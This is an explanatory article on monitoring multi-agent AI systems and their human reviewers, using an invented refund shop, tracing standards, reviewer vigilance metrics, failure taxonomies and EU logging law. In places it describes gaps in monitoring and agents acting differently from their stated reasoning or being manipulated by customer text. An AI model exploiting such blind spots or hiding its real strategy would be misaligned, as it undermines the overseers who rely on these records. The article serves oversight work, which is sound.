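# Monitoring multi-agent AI systems and the people who oversee them

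## What is there to observe when AI agents work together under human supervision?

Monitoring a multi-agent AI system means recording and checking what several AI agents do when they share a task, and what the people in charge of them do. The practice draws on two older fields. Software engineers have long recorded the behaviour of programs that run across many machines, and psychologists have studied since the 1940s how well people watch for rare events. Monitoring agents needs both, because a company that lets software move money or change records often keeps a person in the process. A failure can then start in the software, in the person, or in the interaction between them.

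An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. In the report, "plans" means only that the model produces text that people would call planning if a person had written it. The software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. A company can also use this software to make the agent stop and wait for permission.

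A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share files or memory, or hand work to one another. Ten agents that never affect each other are not a multi-agent system. Often one agent, the coordinator, divides the task among the others. Such systems were still fairly rare outside programming when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026. They found coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks, but no firm that had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions. In customer service, one agent often passes the entire case to the next, so little information can be lost in the handoff. The problems below are most serious in systems where agents decide for themselves what to pass on.

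### A refund system as an example

An online shop handles refunds with four agents and several human reviewers. The shop and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. One agent, the coordinator, receives each customer's request and divides the work among three worker agents. The first worker reads the request and the order history, the second compares the case with the refund policy, and the third makes the payment or closes the case.

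Together the agents take 10,000 actions a day, most of them look-ups and messages. For 1,000 of these, mostly payments, the system shows a reviewer an approval prompt to allow or refuse the action before the agent takes it. Ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful, such as a payment to someone with no right to it or a reply that exposes another customer's address. All ten are among the 1,000 that go to reviewers. This assumption is generous, because in a real shop some harmful ones would probably be among the 9,000 that no person sees in advance.

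### What observability means

The word "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Around 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman asked what an engineer can learn about an aircraft or a chemical reactor from the few quantities that instruments measure, which he called the outputs. He defined the state as the smallest set of numbers that is enough to predict the system's future behaviour. A system is completely observable if measuring its outputs over a finite time is enough to reconstruct the entire state.

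For linear systems, an exact test shows whether the state can be worked out from the measurements. Suppose the state x has n components and changes between measurements by the rule x(k+1) = Φx(k), where Φ is a fixed invertible matrix, and each measurement gives a single number, y(k) = b·x(k). Successive readings give b·x, b·Φx, b·Φ²x and so on, so n readings give n equations in n unknowns. The equations have a unique solution exactly when the vectors b, bΦ, …, bΦⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent, which means that each reading adds information the earlier ones didn't provide.

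The test can fail, for example, when two water tanks lose the same fraction of their water each minute and a single gauge shows their total. Every later reading is the first reading scaled down, so no number of readings reveals how much water each tank held. Adding a gauge to one of the tanks solves the problem.

Nobody has a comparable test for language-model agents, which are nonlinear and whose state does not fit into a short list of numbers. But as with the gauge, there are some questions a company cannot answer no matter how much of the same kind of record it stores.

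Software engineers later took over the word for a practical craft. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open standard for recording software behaviour, defines observability as being able to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. That includes questions nobody thought of beforehand. The craft rests on three kinds of data:

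- A log is a timestamped message from some part of the system.
- A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate per hour.
- A trace follows one request through every component that handles it, and consists of spans, each covering one timed step.

In the refund system, a trace is the linked record of everything the agents and their tools do about one customer's request. A span is one step in that record, such as a model call, a payment or a message to another agent. OpenTelemetry's rule of thumb is that a system has enough instrumentation when developers can find the cause of a problem without adding more.

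### Correct steps and a wrong result

Agents can make mistakes even when the record looks complete. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers run and repair these systems, describes an agent that reschedules medical appointments. The agent should keep the old appointment until the clinic confirms a new one, but it cancels first and then finds no new slot. Every tool call still returns a success code. Another agent handles expense claims and classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. The trace shows that the receipt was read, the expense classified, the policy checked and the claim paid, with every step completed normally.

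In both cases, a person could still find the mistake by reading the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations. When one agent hands work to another, a reader can no longer find the mistake this way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure city and the fare class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent looks faulty on its own. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have exposed the gap.

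The refund system can go wrong in the same way. A customer writes that two items arrived damaged and that the bank has already returned the money for one of them. The first worker's summary omits the bank's refund. Working from that summary, the second worker finds the case within policy, and the third pays for both items. Anyone who scored the second and third workers against the input they received would find no mistake.

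Wang and colleagues separate faults inside an agent, such as bad reasoning or a wrong tool call, from faults between agents, such as an unclear division of work or a garbled message. In their refund example, a policy agent labels a field "reason" where the payment interface expects "refund_reason_code", and the error appears only when the next agent's call fails. An engineer who looked only at the failing agent would repair the wrong agent.

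It is still useful to watch individual agents. Reid and colleagues cite one empirical study that attributed roughly a third of failures to miscoordination between agents, so most had other causes. They also note that many errors that spread through a system begin as an ordinary mistake by one agent. Better individual agents would make fewer bad handoffs, but they would not remove the failures that arise only when agents are combined.

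### An approval that nobody read

A reviewer still has to approve the double payment. The reviewer sees the prompt "refund, two items, eligible under policy" and clicks approve. The shop now has a human approval on file, but the entry is the same whether or not the reviewer opened the customer's message. Reid and colleagues call the wider problem oversight saturation, in which agents produce work faster than people can examine it and approval becomes a reflex. This can continue for a long time before any visible failure.

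Three terms from psychology describe how this happens. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information, so that people miss what the system fails to flag or follow it when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition to this effect. Habituation is a decline in scrutiny after many repetitions of the same kind of request. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier studies that found it after only two or three exposures to a warning. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of occasional targets during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces it back to laboratory work by Mackworth in 1948.

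They could all affect the refund reviewer at once. The reviewer might trust the word "eligible" when it appears in the five-hundredth near-identical prompt at the end of a long shift.

### Measuring how well a reviewer does

Suppose that on one day the shop's reviewers, taken together, handle the 1,000 approval prompts as follows.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 8 (caught) | 2 (missed) | 10 |
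| **Harmless** | 99 (false alarms) | 891 (rightly approved) | 990 |
| **Total** | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewers catch, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that they reject, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of rejected items that are harmful, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. The same table works for a monitor, an automated check that reads the record and raises alerts, with "flagged" in place of "rejected".

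Precision is low here even though the reviewers do a decent job, because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If the reviewers wrongly rejected only 10 items and caught the same number of harmful ones, precision would rise to 44%.

Accuracy and approval rate are poor measures of review when only 10 of 1,000 items should be rejected. A person who approves all 1,000 items unread decides correctly 99% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the reviewers in the table. The approval rate, the share of items that reviewers accept, is 99% for a perfect reviewer and 100% for one who reads nothing, so it barely distinguishes them.

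*Beyond detection rate*, a paper on vigilance research, argues that even the detection rate is misleading on its own, because it mixes a person's ability to tell harmful from harmless with their readiness to object. Signal detection theory separates the two. In its simplest form, it measures ability, or sensitivity, as d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the figures in the table, d′ is about 2.1.

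Some months later, the reviewers might catch only five of the ten. If false alarms have fallen to 17, d′ is still about 2.1, so the reviewers can tell the items apart as well as before but want stronger grounds before rejecting one. If false alarms are still at 99, d′ has dropped to about 1.3, and the reviewers have become worse at telling the items apart. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1960s about which of these changes explains the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for part of the watch, which lowers both catches and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations. With only ten harmful items a day, a drop from eight to five could also be chance, so the shop would need many days of data before drawing any of these conclusions.

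The shop cannot fill in the table from its ordinary records because it does not know which of the 893 approved items were harmful. Someone has to recheck a sample or place known harmful items in the queue.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

So far the reviewers have approved each action before it happens. Only this form of supervision makes the agent wait for a person, so it can stop a bad payment without anybody having to spot it in time. It also requires the shop to make 1,000 separate decisions a day.

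A person can instead let the agents run while watching a live feed or a list of alerts, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Network security analysts already work like this. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them sifting large numbers of alerts, most of them false, in long and monotonous sessions. The supervisor needs the authority to pause an agent or roll back its work. This kind of supervision also leaves little record, because an hour without an interruption may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was watching.

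Auditors review a sample of finished cases, when they have time to reconstruct what happened. But a small sample can miss rare harmful actions. If an auditor draws 100 of the day's 10,000 actions at random, the sample misses all ten harmful ones on about 90% of days. If the auditor draws the 100 from the 1,000 approval items instead, that falls to about 35%.

Auditing also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. Wang and colleagues tested the timing of repair on small automated workflows, including refunds, in which they had planted faults. When repair began only after a run had failed, 99% of runs ended in the correct state, but only half avoided an unsafe operation, the same share as with no repair. When software interrupted faulty runs midway, 87.5% avoided one. The detector caught every planted fault, which is unlikely in ordinary use, so the gain is probably overstated. Interrupting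 runs midway should still help in other settings, because correcting an order later does not undo a change already made to the wrong one.

### Agents, traffic and people

A company has three things to observe, whichever form of supervision it chooses. The most familiar is the agents themselves. Each agent's trajectory shows what it did and includes its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts), which gives some indication of why. Reid and colleagues caution, however, that this text does not always match the strategy the model follows.

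The traffic between agents includes messages, shared files and shared memory. Someone can discover the dropped remark about the bank only by comparing the customer's words with the summary that the second worker received. Coverage, meaning how much of this traffic is recorded, depends partly on who holds the data. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that even a bank willing to pay for full logging would find the records spread across parties that do not share them.

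The people are the least recorded of the three. On the 990 harmless items, a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything without reading it give the same answer, so a record of those approvals can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires other measurements, such as how long a person spent on an item, whether they opened the customer's message, or whether they caught a seeded test, which is a known harmful item placed in the queue with no real effect.

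## How is the traffic between agents recorded?

Engineers record the traffic between agents with a method from ordinary distributed software. Each component stores its own steps, and an identifier that travels with the request lets an engineer reassemble the steps afterwards. The method works well when one agent sends another a message, but less well when agents affect each other through a shared file or belong to different companies.

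### One refund as a trace

Consider again the customer who received two damaged items. When the request arrives, the software around the coordinator generates a trace identifier, a random number that will mark every step in this case. It also opens a span for the coordinator's work and gives that span an identifier of its own. When the coordinator hands the case to the first worker, the software attaches a line like this to the message:

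`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The line is called traceparent, and its layout follows Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C. The example comes from *W3C trace context overview*, part of the documentation for Dapr, a toolkit for distributed programs. According to the grammar in HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the first two digits give the version of the format, the next 32 are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the sender's span. The last two hold settings, such as whether to keep this trace when the shop stores only a sample of traces.

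The first worker's software reads the line and opens a new span. It copies the trace identifier, generates a span identifier, and stores the coordinator's span as the parent. When the worker queries the order database, its software sends a similar line with the worker's span in the third field. The trace identifier stays constant and the parent changes at each hop, according to http.dev, a reference site on web protocols. The spans therefore form a single tree. The language model isn't involved in this process, and the identifiers don't need to be in its input.

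For the damaged items, the tree might look like this, with letters in place of the long span identifiers.

| Span | Parent | Step | Start (s) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Coordinator handles the request | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| B | A | First worker reads the request and writes a summary | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| C | B | Order database returns the order history | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| D | A | Second worker compares the summary with the policy | 6.0 | 4.0 |
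| E | A | Third worker prepares the payment | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| F | E | Reviewer answers the approval prompt | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| G | E | Payment service pays for two items | 17.5 | 0.8 |

The parent column shows which step started which, but not where a step got its information. Spans B and D are both children of the coordinator, although the second worker relied entirely on the first worker's summary. An engineer who wants to know why the shop paid twice still has to read the messages between the agents.

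### When a handoff drops the identifier

Suppose the shop sends cases to the third worker through a home-made queue that copies the text of a message but not the fields around it. The queue drops the traceparent line, so the third worker's software starts a new trace and the same seven steps form two trees instead of one. Dapr, for example, creates a new trace identifier whenever a request arrives without one.

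| Trace | Span | Parent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | none | Coordinator handles the request |
| First | B | A | First worker writes a summary |
| First | C | B | Order database returns the history |
| First | D | A | Second worker checks the policy |
| Second | E | none | Third worker prepares the payment |
| Second | F | E | Reviewer answers the approval prompt |
| Second | G | E | Payment service pays for two items |

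The customer still gets the money and no component reports an error. But the first trace looks like a case that the agents assessed and then dropped, and the second looks like a payment that nobody requested. If the spans include an order number, an engineer can match the two by hand. Otherwise the engineer has to guess from the timestamps, which they can't do reliably when the shop pays several refunds in the same second.

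Coverage is still 100% here because the record includes every step, so the shop needs a separate check on whether the steps are linked. An easy one is to count how many traces start at each agent. Only the coordinator receives customers' requests, so any trace that starts with the third worker means a handoff lost its identifier.

### A vocabulary for what agents do

Trace Context links spans but leaves their contents open. If every vendor picks its own field names, a company that changes its monitoring product has to rewrite its recording code, which is one reason Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, gives for a common vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and a companion document on model calls provide one. They define these operations:

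| Operation | What the span covers |
|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent, either on a remote service or inside the same program |
| `invoke_workflow` | One run of a workflow |
| `execute_tool` | A call to a tool, such as the payment service |
| `retrieval` | A search in a document store or other data source |
| `chat`, `generate_content`, `text_completion` | A request to a model for output |
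| `embeddings` | Converting text into numbers that a search program can compare |

A span can also hold the agent's name and version, the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a conversation identifier. In the refund trace, the operation would be `invoke_agent` for the workers' spans and `execute_tool` for the look-up and payment. The list of operations, as of about version 1.41 in May 2026, has none for the approval prompt in span F, a message from one agent to another, or a write to shared memory. The shop can invent names for these, since OpenTelemetry permits custom values, but other companies' software won't recognise them.

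The conventions still have the status "Development", so the names they define can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A dashboard that queries the old name would return nothing from newer data. In June 2026, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 had moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that this repository had no official release by 21 August, and Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention none since.

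For the double payment, the default settings matter more than the missing names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because this content is often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. A shop that kept the defaults would have a record of the agents' names, timings, token counts and a payment without errors, but not of the customer's remark about the bank or the summary that left it out.

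### What the protocols carry

Agents can pass the identifier along only if their messages have a place for it. Two protocols now carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another, including agents from different companies.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, plus an open `_meta` field for additional information. An accepted MCP proposal reserves three keys in this field: `traceparent`; `tracestate`, which holds data specific to one tracing vendor; and `baggage`, which holds any other values the sender wants to pass along the chain. The MCP project fixed the spelling because a developer who added a prefix to `traceparent`, for instance, would break the trace for everyone else.

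The accepted MCP proposal only settles which key names to use when a program passes trace context along, although Oh (2026), in *Tracing the Agentic Loop*, writes that the July 2026 version of MCP mandates this kind of tracing. Programs at both ends also need code to send and read the context. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, inserts the context into outgoing tool calls and extracts it on the server, so that the server's spans join the caller's trace. MCP's Ruby library delivers the keys unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*). If a tool's server ignores the keys, the caller's trace ends at the tool call.

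Agent2Agent messages have identifiers for the message, the task and the wider exchange, so both sides can match their records even without tracing. The core message format has no dedicated field for trace context, and the protocol's documentation recommends sending it in the headers of the web request instead. The protocol also treats the other agent as opaque by design, so a caller receives its messages, task status and results, but not its reasoning, memory or the tools it used. If the shop's third worker asked a bank's agent whether it had already returned the money, the shop's trace would show a question, a wait of a few seconds and an answer.

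### Recording reasoning and data access

Ordinary tracing covers calls between components. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, add a record of the agent's reasoning, and they divide what they collect into three kinds:

- Operational records cover the calls inside the agent's program, with their arguments, results and durations.
- Cognitive records cover exchanges with the model, including prompts, answers and any chain of thought.
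- Contextual records cover contact with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries, and reads and writes to files.

AgentTrace creates the operational records by replacing each public function of the agent with a wrapper that logs the start, runs the original function, and logs the result or error. Developers therefore don't have to change the agent's code. It creates the contextual records using OpenTelemetry's existing modifications to common web and database libraries. All three kinds of record share a trace identifier, so an engineer could see that the second worker wrote "both items eligible" immediately before a particular query.

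AgentTrace can fill the cognitive record only if the model's provider returns the model's reasoning. It searches the output for reasoning between known markers or in known fields, logs what it finds, and returns the answer without the reasoning. In a system that normally forwards the entire output, the next agent would therefore receive different text when recording is on than when it is off.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe the software as low in overhead, but they report no measurements of its speed or of how much it captures. The software lets an agent continue when recording fails, which is sensible for keeping a service running but can leave gaps in the agent's record.

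### Planting faults in the traffic

A record is more useful if engineers know what a failure looks like in it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records a system and also breaks it on purpose. The tool records each message between agents in two spans, one for sending and one for receiving, with the sender, the receiver, a short preview of the text and a hash (a kind of fingerprint). Other spans cover the session, each phase of the work, each agent's step, and each call to a tool or model.

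A developer can then inject a fault at any of these boundaries. They can delay, drop or shorten a message, or make a tool or the model time out or return garbled output. The affected span stays at its usual place in the tree, with a note about the fault, so the developer can compare a normal run with a faulty one.

The published tests cover only one-second delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues ran 30 programming tasks five times each under three conditions: no fault, a delay in the first model call, and a delay in one message between agents. They measured what they call amplification:

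amplification = (extra running time) / (length of the planted delay)

A value of 1 means a one-second delay makes the whole run one second longer. In a small demonstration with two agents, the mean was 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents with different roles write software together, the means were 48.1 and 59.2.

Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that small delays can cascade through a system with many messages, but their figures support this only weakly. The medians in ChatDev were 13.9 for the model call and 6.6 for the message, which reverses the order of the means, so a few very slow runs must account for much of the means. It is also hard to explain why a pause would add a minute of work when it doesn't change the words in a message. ChatDev's agents write something different on every run, so much of the difference could be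 ordinary variation. The paper doesn't compare two sets of undisturbed runs, which would show how much.

The more relevant experiment for the refund system would use the tool's option to shorten messages. The shop could cut the sentence about the bank from the first worker's summary and see whether any later agent, or the reviewer, notices.

### Shared memory, delayed work and shared files

Suppose the first worker writes its summary to a case note that all four agents can read, instead of sending it to anyone. An hour later, the second worker reads the note. No message passed between them, so there was nothing to attach a traceparent line to. AgentTrace's contextual records could include both the write and the read, and an engineer could match them by the note's name. But if three agents edited the note in the meantime, the engineer couldn't tell from the match which agent wrote the words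 that mattered.

The shop can fix this by storing the writer's span identifier beside each entry. The reader's span can then point back to the writer's span through an OpenTelemetry link. A span has at most one parent, but it can have any number of links, including links to spans in other traces. Seyedghorban and colleagues list faults in shared memory as future work, so their tool cannot yet test this route.

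Links also help with delayed work. If the third worker collects approved refunds and pays twenty of them together at the end of the hour, that one payment has causes in twenty different traces. A more common problem is that tracing software tends to keep the current identifier with the running task, so when a program sets a message aside and another task picks it up later, that task doesn't get the identifier. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* describes a wrapper that prevents this by storing the trace context with the waiting item. Anyone who checks traces automatically also has to decide when a trace is finished, because a check that runs as soon as the coordinator's span closes would miss the payment an hour later.

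When several agents write to the same file, even a complete trace may not show that data was lost. Suppose two agents open the same case file, each adds a line, and each saves the whole file. The second save erases the first agent's line, but the trace contains two normal, successful writes. If the agents run on machines whose clocks differ by half a second, the timestamps may also put the saves in the wrong order.

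Recording the file's hash at every read and write exposes the problem, because the second worker's span would show that it read one version of the file and overwrote another. A storage system with version numbers provides the same evidence and can also reject the second save, which prevents the loss.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

So far the shop has controlled every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and from open environments, which have no central authority.

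When the shop's agent deals with the bank's agent, the trace identifier can cross the boundary, but each company keeps its own spans and so holds only its half of the tree. The bank may also prefer not to adopt an outside identifier, because a careless or hostile sender could use the same one for thousands of unrelated requests. It can instead start its own trace and store the shop's identifier as a link, which is enough to join the halves later if both sides agree to share them. The shop also has reason to be cautious, because any values its developers put in the baggage field for internal use, such as a customer number, would be sent to the bank too.

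Under federated governance, the parties can agree in advance to put a common case number in both logs, keep the logs for the same period, and answer each other's requests for the relevant part. In an open environment, the shop may not know who runs the other agent and so can't make such an agreement. It can then only keep a thorough record of its own side of the exchange.

### Full text, summaries or hashes

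A company that has linked its spans must still decide how much of each message to keep. Only full text reliably lets an engineer compare the customer's letter with the first worker's summary and find the refund error. Keeping full text also takes the most space and puts the most personal data at risk.

Previews and summaries are smaller than full records, but they can leave out important words. AgentTrace keeps summaries of arguments and results, along with excerpts of the reasoning, while Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool keeps a preview of each message. If the customer mentions the bank in the last line of a long letter, a preview of the opening won't include it. If a language model writes the summaries, it could leave out the same remark that the first worker left out.

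The hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter produces a completely different number, and for a long text nobody can feasibly recover the words from the number. With hashes alone, the shop could prove that the second worker received exactly what the first worker sent. In the refund case this would be of little use, because the summary was already wrong when the first worker sent it. Hashes are more useful between organisations. If the shop and the bank each store the hash of a message, they can later check whether they hold the same text without showing it to a third party.

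A hash can reveal a short message. If the bank's agent only ever answers "refunded" or "not refunded", anyone who obtains the hash can hash both answers and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

A company can combine these options. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the full text in a separate store and only a reference on the span, so that the company can restrict who reads the text without restricting who sees the timings. A hash beside the reference would show whether anyone had later altered the text. The conventions do not yet define a common format for these references, and that part is still marked as a to-do.

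### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for what it calls high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public services. A shop's refund agents would probably not count as high-risk, but a group of agents that screens job applicants generally would.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and supervise it in use. The article doesn't mention messages between agents, and it mostly leaves the choice of events to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. It is more specific about systems that use faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. These are the only systems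 whose logs must include who verified the results.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

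None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

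Both retention duties cover only the logs under a company's own control. If an employer rents a screening agent from a vendor, each must keep its own logs. Neither article requires them to use a common identifier, so both could comply fully and still be unable to match their records of the same case.

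## Which signals show that agents are working badly together?

A complete, linked record of the refund agents' work contains thousands of steps a day. Tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems, confirmed that a wrong result often leaves no error code. The shop therefore has to calculate a measure from the record that changes when the agents work badly together, and then rule out harmless reasons for the change.

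Some of these signals, such as an empty field, appear in a single handoff. Others involve which agents contact each other, mistakes that several agents share, or behaviour that changes over a long run.

### What goes wrong, and how often

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced a list of failures that many later studies reuse. They read 150 traces without a fixed list in mind, noted each problem, and merged similar notes into named types until further traces added nothing new. Annotators then labelled the same traces separately, compared their answers and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

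κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

A language model then labelled all of the more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reuses the list, cites the original comparison of this model with the experts, which found 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. From those two figures, the agreement expected by chance works out to about 74%. It is that high because any given failure is absent from most traces, so two labellers who usually answer "absent" will usually agree.

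| Category | Share of failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
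| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The middle category's share is close to the one-third figure that Reid and colleagues cite for miscoordination. But its largest entry, an action that doesn't match the stated reasoning, can occur with only one agent. Without that entry, the category's share falls to about 19%. The error in the refund case, a summary that omits a decisive fact, is the rarest type in the table.

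These shares don't apply well to other systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined three open-source systems and found that incorrect code caused 48% of failures in one and none in another. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the problems it collected from developers' reports on GitHub had no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. Some types of failure also depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, as the list defines them, require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent holds its own context.

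So the shop should probably build its own list of failure types, which is manageable for common failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sampled from 3,211 failed runs and found that 50 were enough to reveal every broad category and 81% of the 26 detailed types. Finding 99% of the detailed types took 2,000 runs, and poor information sharing was among the slowest to appear. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes software that derives such a list from a system's traces, with separate entries for each agent's role.

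### Faults in a single handoff

*AgentAsk* (2025) labelled every message between agents in 824 logs and sorted the errors into four kinds. A summary that omits a bank's refund is a data gap, and one that gives the wrong price is signal corruption. Referential drift occurs when two agents use "the item" for different items, and a capability gap occurs when an agent sends a request to another that lacks the necessary tool. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

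People can recognise these errors by reading the messages. Finding them automatically requires counts or scores, each of which can also rise for a harmless reason.

| Sign of trouble | Calculation | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | Share of handoffs with a required field left empty | The field doesn't apply to the case |
| Dropped content | Share of facts in the source text that reappear in the summary | A good summary omits irrelevant facts |
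| Ignored replies | Share of replies that don't change what the recipient does next | The reply confirmed the recipient's plan |
| Repeated work | Calls in one trace with the same tool and the same arguments | The first call timed out |
| Loops | Repeated sequences of calls with nearly the same content | The agent is waiting for a slow service |
| Endless delegation | Number of levels in the trace's tree | The task has many real sub-tasks |
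| Stopping early | Share of closed cases without a compulsory step | The customer withdrew the request |

Missing fields are the easiest signal to count, and how often they occur depends heavily on the model. In *MASLab* (2025), formatting errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three test sets, but that result comes from one system running on a small model from 2024.

Dropped content is harder to measure because the share of facts a summary keeps doesn't show whether the missing ones matter. If the first worker's summary keeps five of the six facts in the customer's letter about the damaged items, it scores 83%, but the missing fact could change the decision. Another summary could leave out a long story about a birthday party and score 50% without harming the case. The shop would do better to list the few facts that can change a decision, such as an earlier refund, and require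 the first worker to fill in a field for each.

To test properly whether an agent ignored a reply, the shop has to run the agent again without it. Language models vary from run to run, so the shop needs several runs with the reply and several without. If the second worker finds a case eligible in nine of ten runs with the coordinator's answer and nine of ten without it, the answer probably made no difference. *Ask Your Advisor* studied agents that could consult a stronger model. Ignored advice was a notable cause of failure on programming tasks when the consultations were imposed from outside, but it was much less common on customer-service tasks.

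Detecting a loop requires checking both the pattern of calls and their content. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes a detector that looks for a repeating pattern of calls and also compares the content of each repetition. An agent that checks twenty different orders repeats the pattern but not the content, so the detector doesn't flag it. Wang, Pei and colleagues mention agents that keep passing a task to new sub-agents until the system reaches its depth limit or times out. Each of these calls may look new, so the signal to monitor is the depth of the tree of spans, which grows with every delegation.

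### Who contacts whom

A message graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent it messages, labelled with the number of messages. The shop could compute the graph from the message spans that Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool records. If agents also communicate through case notes, the shop would have to add an arrow from the writer of each note to every agent that reads it.

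Suppose the shop handles 1,000 cases a day. For each one, the coordinator sends one message to each of the three workers and gets one back, which makes 6,000 messages. The coordinator takes part in all of them, so it's a hub by design. The second worker takes part in 2,000, or 33%. One day, in 300 of the cases, the second worker sends a question directly to the first worker and gets an answer. The total rises to 6,600 messages, the second worker's share rises to 39%, and two new arrows appear in the graph, one in each direction between those two workers.

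A new arrow could be the beginning of a loop, or a sign that a customer's text has manipulated the second worker. The second worker might instead be asking whether the bank has already paid, which would be an improvement, since failure to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' data. A developer might also have permitted direct questions the night before. A new arrow is therefore a reason to read some of the messages and check recent software changes before stopping the system.

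Messages should be counted per case, because a busy day raises the total even when the agents work as usual. A sharp rise in messages per case may be what Wang, Pei and colleagues call a message storm, in which agents exhaust their resources by talking to each other.

There is little evidence that such graphs predict failures. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't test whether theirs works as an alarm. Wang, Sun and colleagues observe that most methods assign their result to an agent, a step or a run, even when the problem lies in an interaction. They call for more work on handoffs and communication channels.

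### Agents that make the same mistake

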